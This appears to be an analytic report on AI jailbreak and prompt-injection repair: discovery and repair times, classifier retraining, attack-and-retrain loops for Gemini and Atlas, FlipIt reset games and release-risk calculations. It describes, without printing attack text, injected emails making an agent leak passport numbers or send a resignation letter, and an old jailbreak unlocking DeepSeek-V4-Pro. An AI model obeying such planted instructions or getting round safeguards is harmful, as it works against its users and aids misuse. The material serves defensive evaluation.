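To repair a weakness, someone has to notice the attack, and engineers then have to reproduce it, build a fix, test it and roll it out to all users.

A developer can time the last four stages before launch by holding a drill. The red team gives the engineers a working jailbreak they haven't seen, and someone records when each stage ends. The drill can't measure how long the developer would take to notice a jailbreak, because the red team reveals it at the start. That time depends on how the developer monitors use, so it needs a separate estimate. The developer should run several drills, at least one starting on a Friday night, and keep the slowest time as well as the median.

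Reproducing a jailbreak can be slow because a model's answers vary. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, engineers need to try it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. After the fix, 29 failures in a row are good evidence that it works less often than before, but showing that it works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive failures.

Few developers publish their repair times. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that a classifier can often be adjusted in 1 to 10 days, while a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months to fix. The choice of response depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users.

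*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down repair by stage. It describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor sells to screen conversations with language models, and an automated system that has been repairing the classifier since April 2026.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | 5 hours |
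| Automated checks remove or return bad examples | 3 hours |
| The classifier retrains | 6 hours |
| Extra training, needed in two of six repairs | 8 hours |

A repair therefore takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. The table leaves out the time before someone notices the threat and the time for release review, which Ming and colleagues say is one of the things now limiting the pace. The system also needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it starts, so if those come from customers' traffic, at least 30 suspect conversations have already taken place.

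Capacity matters as well as speed. Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months. Its staff used to handle three or four a month, so at that pace they would have handled six to eight and left a backlog of seven to nine. The automated system closed 14. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

### Examples, families and causes

A fast repair helps little if attackers can quickly get around it. A fix may stop only the reported attack, stop all similar attacks, or remove the underlying cause. KataGo's passing rule removed a cause, but training on the ring attack stopped only some of the attacks similar to it.

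A repair drill can test whether a fix removes the cause of a weakness or only blocks the reported jailbreak. Engineers first rerun that jailbreak. People who didn't build the fix then write variants of it, and finally a red team that knows what has changed attacks the repaired system. A fix that passes only the first test delays attackers very little. If the variants and the red team also fail after a serious effort, the fix may have removed the cause, although no test result can prove it.

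Each fix also needs a test on harmless requests that look like the attack. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test, based on 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave real help with a harmful request. For each case, it generates 19 rewordings of the request, which the repaired model should refuse, and 10 harmless requests that share its structure or its alarming words, which the model should answer.

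One study tested four repair methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Some methods stopped most of the harmful rewordings but also made the model refuse many similar, harmless requests. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, barely changed, so a developer who checked only the reported attack and a general benchmark would have approved these repairs. Retraining a separate filter is a different kind of repair and may not cause the same amount of damage, but the same test would work for it.

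### Learning from one example

Much of the work measuring repair starts with Peng, Michael and colleagues' *Rapid Response* (2024). They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release, and proposed judging a defence by how well it recovers after a few successful attacks have been observed.

One study tested three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each behind a classifier that screened users' prompts. It used six jailbreaking strategies and five ways of repairing the system. Each repair method was given one or more successful examples of every strategy, then tested on new attacks of the same kind and on variants of the strategies that weren't in the examples.

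All five methods rely on generating examples similar to a captured jailbreak. A language model summarises the jailbreak's approach and writes another in the same style for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 such attempts for each strategy. The most successful method then retrains the classifier on the results, mixed with harmless prompts. From a single example, the classifier might learn to block only one topic or turn of phrase. Hundreds of examples on different topics make their shared style the most useful thing to learn.

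After seeing one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Much of the reduction came from the generated examples. Averaged over both groups, attacks on the retrained system succeeded 12% of the time without generated examples and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 generation attempts. Another method, which wrote text-matching rules, also did well on the original attacks, but its performance dropped much more on the variants because it had mostly learned the specific examples rather than the general kind of attack.

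All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. But their harmless prompts were an easy test. They came from a public collection of ChatGPT queries already filtered for inappropriate content, so few would have resembled an attack the way Canesse and colleagues' neighbours do. The classifier had also trained on prompts from that collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped.

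The bigger limitation is that the variants were fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues chose them as plausible next moves, but nobody searched for attacks that the repaired classifier still let through. Real attackers do, and they can retry. Suppose an attack worked half the time before the repair. A 15-fold cut leaves a variant with a 3.3% chance per attempt, so someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 82% chance of getting through at least once. With a 240-fold cut, that chance is 10%. An attacker who responds to the repair would probably do better than either figure. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may design attacks around it.

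### Harm that comes before the repair

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. Rapid repair therefore doesn't stop the first few misusers or protect their victims. This is tolerable for petty fraud, but not when one answer can cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid repair alone may be inadequate in such cases.

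The time a developer has to repair a weakness depends on how long misuse takes. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise who wanted to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. A repair in 1 to 10 days would interrupt that project if Anthropic noticed the jailbreak early. In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, having a jailbreak evidently didn't give participants everything at once, since those who had already extracted answers to seven of eight chemical-weapons questions still needed at least three hours of active work for the last one.

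Anthropic is less sure about someone who gets a good plan in one short session and then carries it out without the model. It left most such cases out of its main analysis because it thought them less likely. If that judgement is wrong, fast repair would do little to prevent the most serious harm, so the safeguard has to work on the first attempt.

### Repair in live use

Later work has moved from repairing a filter once to keeping it up to date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and found that it got worse over the next nine. Regular retraining kept up with the attacks, even when the detector supplied its own labels, because the attacks changed slowly enough. This is encouraging for gradual change in attacks, but a detector that labels its own training data can't learn much from an attack it misses entirely.

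*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an existing filter, LlamaGuard, blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks when they were of kinds it hadn't trained on. The paper proposes a filter that looks for inputs unlike its training data and updates itself on them. This filter blocked all the test attacks after a median of two updates, though its F1 score on familiar data was then only 0.85.

Ming and colleagues later tested this design on six threats that had got past Sangfor's filter. The filter never adapted to two of them, both forms of misinformation written in ordinary language, because nothing about them looked unusual enough to trigger an update. A system that starts its own repairs is therefore limited by how well its trigger detects threats.

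Another approach is to update the filter on a timetable, without waiting for an alarm. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new public jailbreak datasets at an interval the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and favours popular ones. But as *PrompTrend* showed, formal collections lag behind online communities, so a filter that learns from popular datasets will usually be late.

Sangfor's results are the best evidence so far that quick repairs can work outside a laboratory. On requests about gambling, the original filter caught 43% of harmful ones and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. On role-play requests, the filter already caught 97% of harmful ones but wrongly blocked 67% of harmless ones, which the repair cut to under 2%. Ming and colleagues got these results by pairing each batch of harmful examples with harmless ones.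 For gambling, the harmless examples were all about gambling too, so the filter couldn't get good results by blocking every request on the subject.

The system deploys a repaired filter automatically only if it has an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Small losses could still add up to a large one over several rounds, but they didn't. The filter scored 96.7 on the first threat after being repaired against it and 96.2 five repairs later, probably because each round retrains on all the examples kept from earlier rounds.

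These tests used the same techniques that had prompted the repairs, including independent versions of three of them. No new attacker tried to get past the repaired filter. The 14 closed threats are therefore good evidence about known families of attack, but little evidence of how soon an attacker could find the next one.

### Attack-and-retrain loops for agents

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages can encounter a prompt injection even if its user does nothing wrong. Developers have tried to preempt these attacks by building automated attackers, training the model against the attacks they discover, and then attacking it again.

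*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one such round. Google's researchers used three automated attacks to make Gemini 2.0 send a user's private information to an outsider. They trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks paired with safe responses, then reran the three attacks, letting each adapt to the new model. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best version of each attack extracted a passport number. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

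| Automated attack | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The researchers report an average reduction of about 47%, which on these figures means 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Retraining almost entirely stopped Beam Search, which produces strings no person would write, even on the tool left out of training. It did much less against attacks in natural language, and TAP was almost as successful as before on the unfamiliar tool. TAP did not need a longer search either, taking 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5 in both cases, fewer than against Gemini 2.0.

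The same researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing old attacks that they had tuned to Gemini 2.0. These attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that if they had run only this test, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The comparison isn't exact, since the old attacks covered other tools and kinds of data, but it gives some idea of how much a test with a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a repair works.

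Adding a second layer of defense helped more than retraining did. The researchers added a warning to the model's instructions not to reveal private information after reading outside material. With the warning, the TAP attack succeeded on the calendar task 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, because people sometimes want an agent to pass on private information. This result also covers only one attack on one task.

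OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. Fortune (2025) reported in October that several users had already shown working prompt injections against it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December, describes an automated attacker that learns by trial and error. It can test each attack in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

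OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the Atlas agent. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and released the update to all users. When OpenAI finds an attack before outsiders do, it can repair the weakness before users are exposed. But OpenAI doesn't report the attacks' success rates before or after the update, or how long the repair took, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gray Swan's later successes against GPT-6 Astra suggest this is still true.

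### A jailbreak that outlived its model

A repair also has to survive the next release. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for the research group FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request, with about 15 minutes of effort. They also tried two attacks of their own, which took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

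Anyone who had kept the old jailbreak could use it on the new model, so their discovery time was zero. DeepSeek could have learned this before release by keeping a list of public jailbreaks and testing each new version against all of them. A model that fails this test plainly isn't ready, though passing it doesn't show that a model is safe, as Google's old attacks demonstrate. Sangfor's check on earlier threats serves the same purpose.

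Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company can still add a filter or update the model. It can't repair the copies that people have downloaded, so their repair time, R, is infinite, and D / (D + R) falls to zero over time.

### Resetting on a schedule

The repairs discussed so far depend on someone noticing the attack. When attackers stay hidden, a developer can instead regularly replace whatever they may have compromised, as companies do with passwords. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) shows when this is worthwhile.

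In their game, a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any moment by paying a cost, and neither learns who was in control until they next move. Let k₀ and k₁ be the costs of a move for the defender and the attacker, measured in days of control, and let α₀ and α₁ be their moves per day. If both move at regular intervals with a random start, and the defender moves at least as often, the chance that an attack falls between two resets is α₁/α₀. The attacker then holds the resource for half of that interval on average. So

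Defender's benefit = 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀

Attacker's benefit = α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁.

If the defender's reset rate α₀ is above 1/(2k₁), where k₁ is the value of the resources an attack uses, the attacker loses more than it gains, however often it attacks. Resetting that often is worthwhile for the defender only if each reset uses few resources. For example, suppose a reset uses resources worth one day of control and an attack uses resources worth four. In equilibrium, the defender resets every 8 days, the attacker attacks every 32, and the defender has control 87.5% of the time. If the two values are swapped, the defender has control only 12.5% of the time.

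The basic game has no alarms, but a rough comparison is easy to add. Suppose attackers break in every 50 days and a reset costs a quarter of a day. The defender's benefit is highest with a reset every

√(2 × 0.25 × 50) = 5 days.

Attackers then have control 5% of the time and the resets take up another 5%, for a total loss of 10%. A defender who waits for an alarm resets only after a break-in, but loses control for the N days until the alarm sounds. The total loss is then (N + 0.25)/50, which reaches 10% when N is 4.75 days. Regular resets are therefore better if break-ins take more than about five days to detect. If attackers are usually detected within a day, waiting for the alarm loses much less time.

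A fixed timetable, however, is seriously weak against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened, because the attacker can move immediately after the next one and keep control for almost the whole interval. To make that unprofitable, the defender has to reset twice as often, at a rate above 1/k₁. A defender who resets less often should randomise the intervals. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, reports the best results against such an attacker when the defender waits a fixed time after each reset and then a random time. When an attack cost four times as much as a reset, this gave the defender a benefit of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for purely random timing. Attackers can tell that a jailbreak has stopped working by trying it, so AI developers should assume that their attackers see each reset.

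FlipIt fits some parts of an AI service well. For example, replacing an account key makes any stolen copy useless, even if no one noticed the theft. The developer can also periodically recheck the customers it has exempted from its filters.

Van Dijk and colleagues' model fits jailbreaks less well, because in it every reset restores control. DeepSeek's new model didn't stop the old jailbreak, and a filter retrained on much the same data may keep the same gaps. Before relying on scheduled retraining, a developer should leave some jailbreaks that worked on the previous version out of the training data, then count how many still work on the new one. If most of them do, retraining more often will add cost and do little to shorten the time an undetected jailbreak keeps working.

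## Calculating whether the expected benefit exceeds the harm

A developer that has estimated discovery and repair times can work out roughly how much harm a release will do. The easiest case is harm that people can recover from, such as card fraud that a bank later refunds. With F for the mean discovery time in days (D will stand for damage below) and R for the mean repair time, the share of time when the system isn't intact is

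Exposed share = R / (F + R).

Suppose a system brings a benefit worth 1 each day and does harm worth 5 on each day it is exposed. If F is 30 days and R is 3, attackers have a way in 9% of the time. The harm averages 0.45 a day, which is less than the benefit, so the release is worthwhile. If F is only 5 days, attackers have a way in 37.5% of the time and the harm averages 1.88 a day, so the release does more harm than good. Cutting R from 3 days to 1 lowers the harm to 0.83 a day, which makes the release worthwhile again.

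With a benefit of b per day and harm of h per exposed day, the release passes if

F / R > h/b − 1.

In this example, F has to be more than four times R.

The harm h is the extra harm from releasing the system compared with not releasing it, so it may be close to zero for a fraud detector that replaces a broken one. For a general-purpose model, h includes harm from any uplift the model gives adversaries.

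The rule also counts every exposed day equally, which probably understates the harm from slow repairs. Suppose a developer fixes nine weaknesses in one day each and a tenth in 21 days, for a mean of 3 days. If misuse grows steadily as word of a jailbreak spreads, the harm from each weakness rises with the square of the time it stays open. The slow repair then accounts for 441 of the 450 units of harm, or 98%.

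The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. The danger was presumably much smaller than if the public had had the same access, because the users were contractors. But a developer that estimated R only from repair drills would not have included a gap that long in its calculation.

### From evasion time to expected harm

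For rarer and larger harms, nobody can read h off past losses. A red team can measure how hard a model's safeguards are to evade, but Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, wrote that relating this effort to overall risk needed more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, proposed a way to do it. Their model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It needs these inputs:

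- a, the expected number of attempts per year;
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- T, the time an attacker invests, which varies between attackers and has probability density f(t);
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds without the AI system;
- p_pre(t), the same chance with the system but no safeguards;
- Q, the number of harmful requests per day that an attacker would make to the unguarded system;
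- E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards, which comes from red-team tests.

The expected damage per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

To find the chance of success with safeguards, p_post, Clymer and colleagues shift the unguarded curve. Someone who makes r requests to an unguarded model has spent r/Q days. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) days to get equally far, so

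p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The uplift from releasing the model is the risk calculated with p_post minus the risk calculated with p_none. (Here uplift means the total harm added by all attackers, not the help that one person gets.)

The formula that Clymer and colleagues give for the risk without AI has p_pre where it should have p_none. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they define p_none for this purpose and use it nowhere else. Anyone who copies the formula as printed will subtract the risk from an unguarded model, so any safeguard that slows attackers at all will make the uplift negative.

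Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half 100. The chance of success after t days is t/10,000 without AI and t/2,000 with an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards takes half of an attacker's time, progress is half as fast, so the chance with safeguards is t/4,000.

| | Success in 30 days | Success in 100 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3% | 1% | 0.13 |
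| Model with safeguards | 0.75% | 2.5% | 0.325 |
| Model without safeguards | 1.5% | 5% | 0.65 |

With safeguards, the uplift is 0.325 − 0.13 = 0.195 successes a year. If someone shares a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless, the uplift rises to 0.52. The misprinted formula would give −0.325 with safeguards, which would wrongly mean that releasing the model prevents attacks.

Suppose each success does $1 billion of damage and the model's benefits are worth $300 million a year. The expected harm is $195 million while the safeguards work, so the release passes, and $520 million without them, so it fails. If a jailbreak is available for a share x of the time, the expected harm in millions of dollars is 195 + 325x, which reaches 300 when x is about 32%. The decision depends on that share here too, but the developer now has an estimate of the harm instead of a guess at h.

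### What the curves leave out

In the example, the safeguards halve the risk because the success curves are straight lines. With other shapes, the reduction can be much larger or smaller. If an attacker using an unguarded model has no chance of success before 60 days of work and a 5% chance after that, the 100-day attempts would produce 0.5 successes a year. Safeguards that halve the pace raise the requirement to 120 days, and no attempt lasts that long. But if the model provides all its useful help in the first 10 days, the same safeguards only extend that period to 20 days, and every attacker still has time to get all the help.

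A universal jailbreak also changes how E(r) grows. In the example, each request takes extra time, but an attacker with a universal jailbreak spends that time only once, to find it, and can then make as many requests as they like. If every attacker needed 10 days to find one, the expected successes would be 0.55 a year and the uplift 0.42, which isn't much better than having no safeguards. A red team's estimate of how long a jailbreak takes to find is therefore reassuring only if that time is long compared with the length of an attempt.

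Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The riskiest assumption is probably that the number of attempts stays fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift in cyberattacks: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to hit larger or better-defended victims. The worked example includes only the first. If the model also led to 10 more attempts a year, the uplift with safeguards would rise from 0.195 to 0.36. If attackers instead chose targets worth twice as much, the added harm would equal 0.52 successes at the old level of damage, the same as if there were no safeguards.

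The success curves are also hard to measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure uplift by watching people use a model, because benchmarks don't measure how much more harm a person could do with it than with ordinary tools. This is surely better evidence, but it is expensive to collect when success is rare. An experiment would need roughly 280 people in each group, each working for 100 days, to reliably distinguish a 1% success rate from a 5% one. In practice, developers will test people on smaller tasks, and experts will have to guess how success at those tasks translates into success at the whole project.

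### Safety cases and the response deadline

Clymer and colleagues built their model for use in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm. They break this into narrower claims that a reviewer can dispute separately. One is that only one route to harm matters, and another is that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the limit. A third is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the system does.

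The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of a developer that releases an assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set limit, keeps red-teaming it after release, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if nothing else works. The paper presents this as a way to base release decisions on openly stated thresholds instead of a loose collection of test results.

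Clymer and colleagues checked whether acting within a month was fast enough by simulating many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer who acted within one month would have been in time. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and a developer would have to rerun the simulation with its own estimates.

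The worked example shows where such a delay comes from. Suppose attackers succeed or fail only at the end of an attempt. Just after the jailbreak appears, people finishing their attempts have had almost no time to use it. The yearly rate of uplift then climbs as follows:

| Days since the jailbreak | Uplift, successes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.195 |
| 21 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.345 |
| 52 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

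If the limit is 0.40, the developer has 52 days, so a one-month deadline is safe. If the limit is 0.30, it has 21 days, and a one-month deadline is too long. The developer therefore has to base the deadline on the limit and on how long attempts take, and can't copy it from another company's safety case.

Closing the jailbreak doesn't undo the progress attackers have made with it. If the developer closes it on day 30, uplift is still 0.27 on day 60 and doesn't return to 0.195 until day 130. The simulation also assumes a jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. If it does, the limit may arrive sooner.

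Much of the evidence in this safety case is expert judgement, such as the judgements that the test requests are representative and that the model's inputs are conservative. Readers can see those judgements in the argument, but they may still be wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and warns that these cases may create a false sense of safety when developers can't list all the dangers. Adaptive attackers make such a list especially hard to complete.

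A safety case also has to influence the decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't secretly work against the people overseeing them. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or meant it only as research. A developer could avoid this doubt by writing down, before the tests, which results would stop the release.

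### Harm that is fast or irreversible

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month deadline is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers.

If the harm comes in the first hours after a break, it depends on how often attackers break the system, not on the share of time the system is exposed. Breaks happen 365/(F + R) times a year, where F is the number of days attackers take to find a weakness and R is the number of days the developer takes to fix it. With F at 30 and R at 3, that is about 11 breaks a year. Cutting R to 1 raises the figure to nearly 12, because attackers start on the next weakness sooner. If each break has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a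 year is about 11%. Doubling F roughly halves that chance. The developer can also make each break less dangerous, for example by removing the hazardous ability from the model, if it can do so reliably.

Irreversible harm is another difficulty, because the developer can't learn from it and do better next time. Shah and colleagues say developers can't wait to see severe harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. A bank can release a fraud detector, measure its losses for a month and correct its estimate of h, but no one can estimate the damage from an engineered pandemic that way.

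### Testing the answer against the guesses

Since so many inputs are guesses, the developer should find out which of them could reverse the decision. For the exposure rule, with a benefit of 1 and harm of 5 per exposed day, the average daily benefit minus harm is:

| Mean discovery time | Repair in 1 day | Repair in 3 days | Repair in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | +0.84 | +0.55 | −0.25 |
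| 5 days | +0.17 | −0.88 | −2.33 |
| 2 days | −0.67 | −2.00 | −3.17 |

A drop from the top row to the bottom one is quite possible. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with outsiders it paid to attack its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. On eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months. A developer who had estimated F from the outsiders' results should check whether the release would still pass if attackers built a similar system. With these numbers, the release would not pass even with one-day repairs.

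Averaging the uncertain inputs before calculating the harm is also a mistake. Suppose F is equally likely to be 30 days or 5, and R is 3. The harm is 0.45 a day if F is 30 and 1.88 if F is 5, an average of 1.16, so the release fails. Using the mean F of 17.5 would give a harm of only 0.73, and the release would seem to pass. The two results differ because a short discovery time raises the harm by more than a long one lowers it.

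In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a range of values for each input to the risk model. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and recalculates the risk each time. This produces a distribution of possible harm, which shows the developer both the average harm and the chance of something much worse. The distribution is only as accurate as the experts' ranges, which will be too narrow if the experts all overlook the same possibilities.

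For the uplift example, changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Uplift, successes per year | Expected harm below $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | Yes |
| 5 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 80 attempts a year | 0.78 | No |
| The model attracts 10 more attempts | 0.36 | No |
| Evasion takes four-fifths of attackers' time | 0 | Yes |
| The safeguards fail | 0.52 | No |

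The number of attempts matters as much as anything a red team can measure, but hardly anyone has data on it. The fifth row shows that imperfect safeguards can remove the model's entire benefit to an attacker once evading them takes up four-fifths of the attacker's time.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much extra damage cybercrime would cause if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model used in Project Glasswing. For each type of attack, they multiplied the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the damage that would occur without AI. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion a year. For other kinds of release, they multiplied this figure by a factor for how much access attackers would have, with public access set at 1.

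They compared the result with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They then tested the estimate in two ways. About 73% of it came from phishing and other common crime, where AI may also help defenders. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and if they prevented all of it, to $18.25 billion. The estimate also scales with the current worldwide cost of cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion but could be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. At the low end, the added harm is still about $13.6 billion.

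The conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm holds in both tests, but the conclusion about access for vetted customers doesn't. To keep the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level on the central estimate, or 0.7% if cybercrime costs $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of how much vetting reduces access, so they treat these percentages as targets for auditors to check.

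Even the firmer conclusion depends on inputs that the tests didn't vary. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves and describe them as illustrative. The central estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure for public access to be below $1 billion. Four inputs that were each three times too high would be enough, since together they would make the estimate 81 times too high. Anterola and colleagues say the calculation should inform the thresholds at which companies add safeguards, not decide whether to release a system. The calculation also leaves out most of the benefits, so it can't show whether a release would do more good than harm.

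### Expected value, risk limits and worst cases

Other industries often set fixed limits on risk instead of weighing expected benefit against expected harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For risks between such limits, safety engineers commonly use the ALARP principle, which requires operators to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

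The argument for using expected value is that a fixed limit on risk doesn't account for benefits. A limit might block a model that prevents far more harm than it causes, yet allow a useless one because its risk is small. Expected value also lets a developer compare different kinds of options on one scale.

The case for fixed limits is strong when the developer would otherwise weigh the benefits and harms itself. A company that profits from a release has an incentive to overestimate the benefits, and the people harmed most may receive few of them. A limit set before the results are known is harder to argue around. Ziosi and colleagues also note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and when harms can't be quantified. In aviation, a government agency, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

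But even with a limit, a company still needs estimates. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case whose main claim is that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. To show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, a company would need about 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or 7,500 years. It therefore has to rely on models like the ones above, which include many guesses. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have decades of data on parts that don't change their behaviour to defeat the tests.

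AI companies seldom set a limit on the probability of severe harm they will accept. Most use capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do certain things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI hadn't stated the highest probability of such harm it would accept.

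Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires regular reports that explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still expects to keep the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons low, but says it can't make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

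A developer's choice of what to compare its model with therefore matters. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, one more model adds little harm. But suppose three companies are each about to release a model that would give 0.195 uplift on its own. Each can reason that the other two will release anyway, so its own contribution is close to zero. All three then release, and none includes the 0.195 uplift in its estimate of harm. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that risk can gradually increase unnoticed if developers keep comparing new models with the latest ones.

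Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, adds that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even when it proceeds. Such a signal informs the public about the risk without reducing it.

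Worst-case rules go further than limits and ignore probabilities. The developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The main argument for worst-case rules is that a small error in estimating the tiny probability of an irreversible harm can greatly change the expected value. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the related idea of red lines to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints.

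An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. The numbers are the net benefit in each situation:

| | Safeguards hold (90%) | Frequent breaks (9%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −50 | −1,000 | 75.5 |
| Release to a limited group | 40 | 20 | −50 | 37.3 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing to everyone has the highest expected value, but the worst-case rule favours not releasing. If the chance of losing more than 100 must be no higher than 1 in 1,000, the wide release is ruled out, and the limited release is the better of the two remaining options.

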